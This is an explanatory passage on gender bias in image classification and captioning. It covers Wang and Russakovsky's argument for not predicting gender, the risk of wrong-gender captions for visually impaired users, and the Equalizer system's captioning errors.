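Wang and Russakovsky argue that there are very few good reasons to predict someone's gender from a picture. A classifier that doesn't predict gender can't produce label-to-group amplification, which was most of the amplification they measured on COCO. Similarly, a captioning system could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman".

Nair and colleagues note that people with visual impairments use automatic captions, and that a caption with the wrong gender could mislead them. Using "person" instead avoids this mistake but leaves out information that some users may want.

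Trying to predict gender more accurately can introduce other errors. Wang and Russakovsky give further examples in which Equalizer, the captioning system that described a woman as wearing a bikini, corrected the gender but got other details wrong. An ordinary system described one picture as a man standing in front of a market selling bananas. Equalizer recognised a woman, but described her as wearing a red dress and holding an umbrella. These errors may occur because the systems write captions word by word, so the word "woman" can influence everything that follows.

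Writing "person" would remove that influence, but the picture would still show a woman, and the network could still associate her with certain objects. The same applies to a classifier that predicts only activities. Developers who stop predicting gender therefore still need gender labels for their test pictures to find out whether gender affects the other predictions. Wang and Russakovsky would prefer that the people in the pictures provide these labels.
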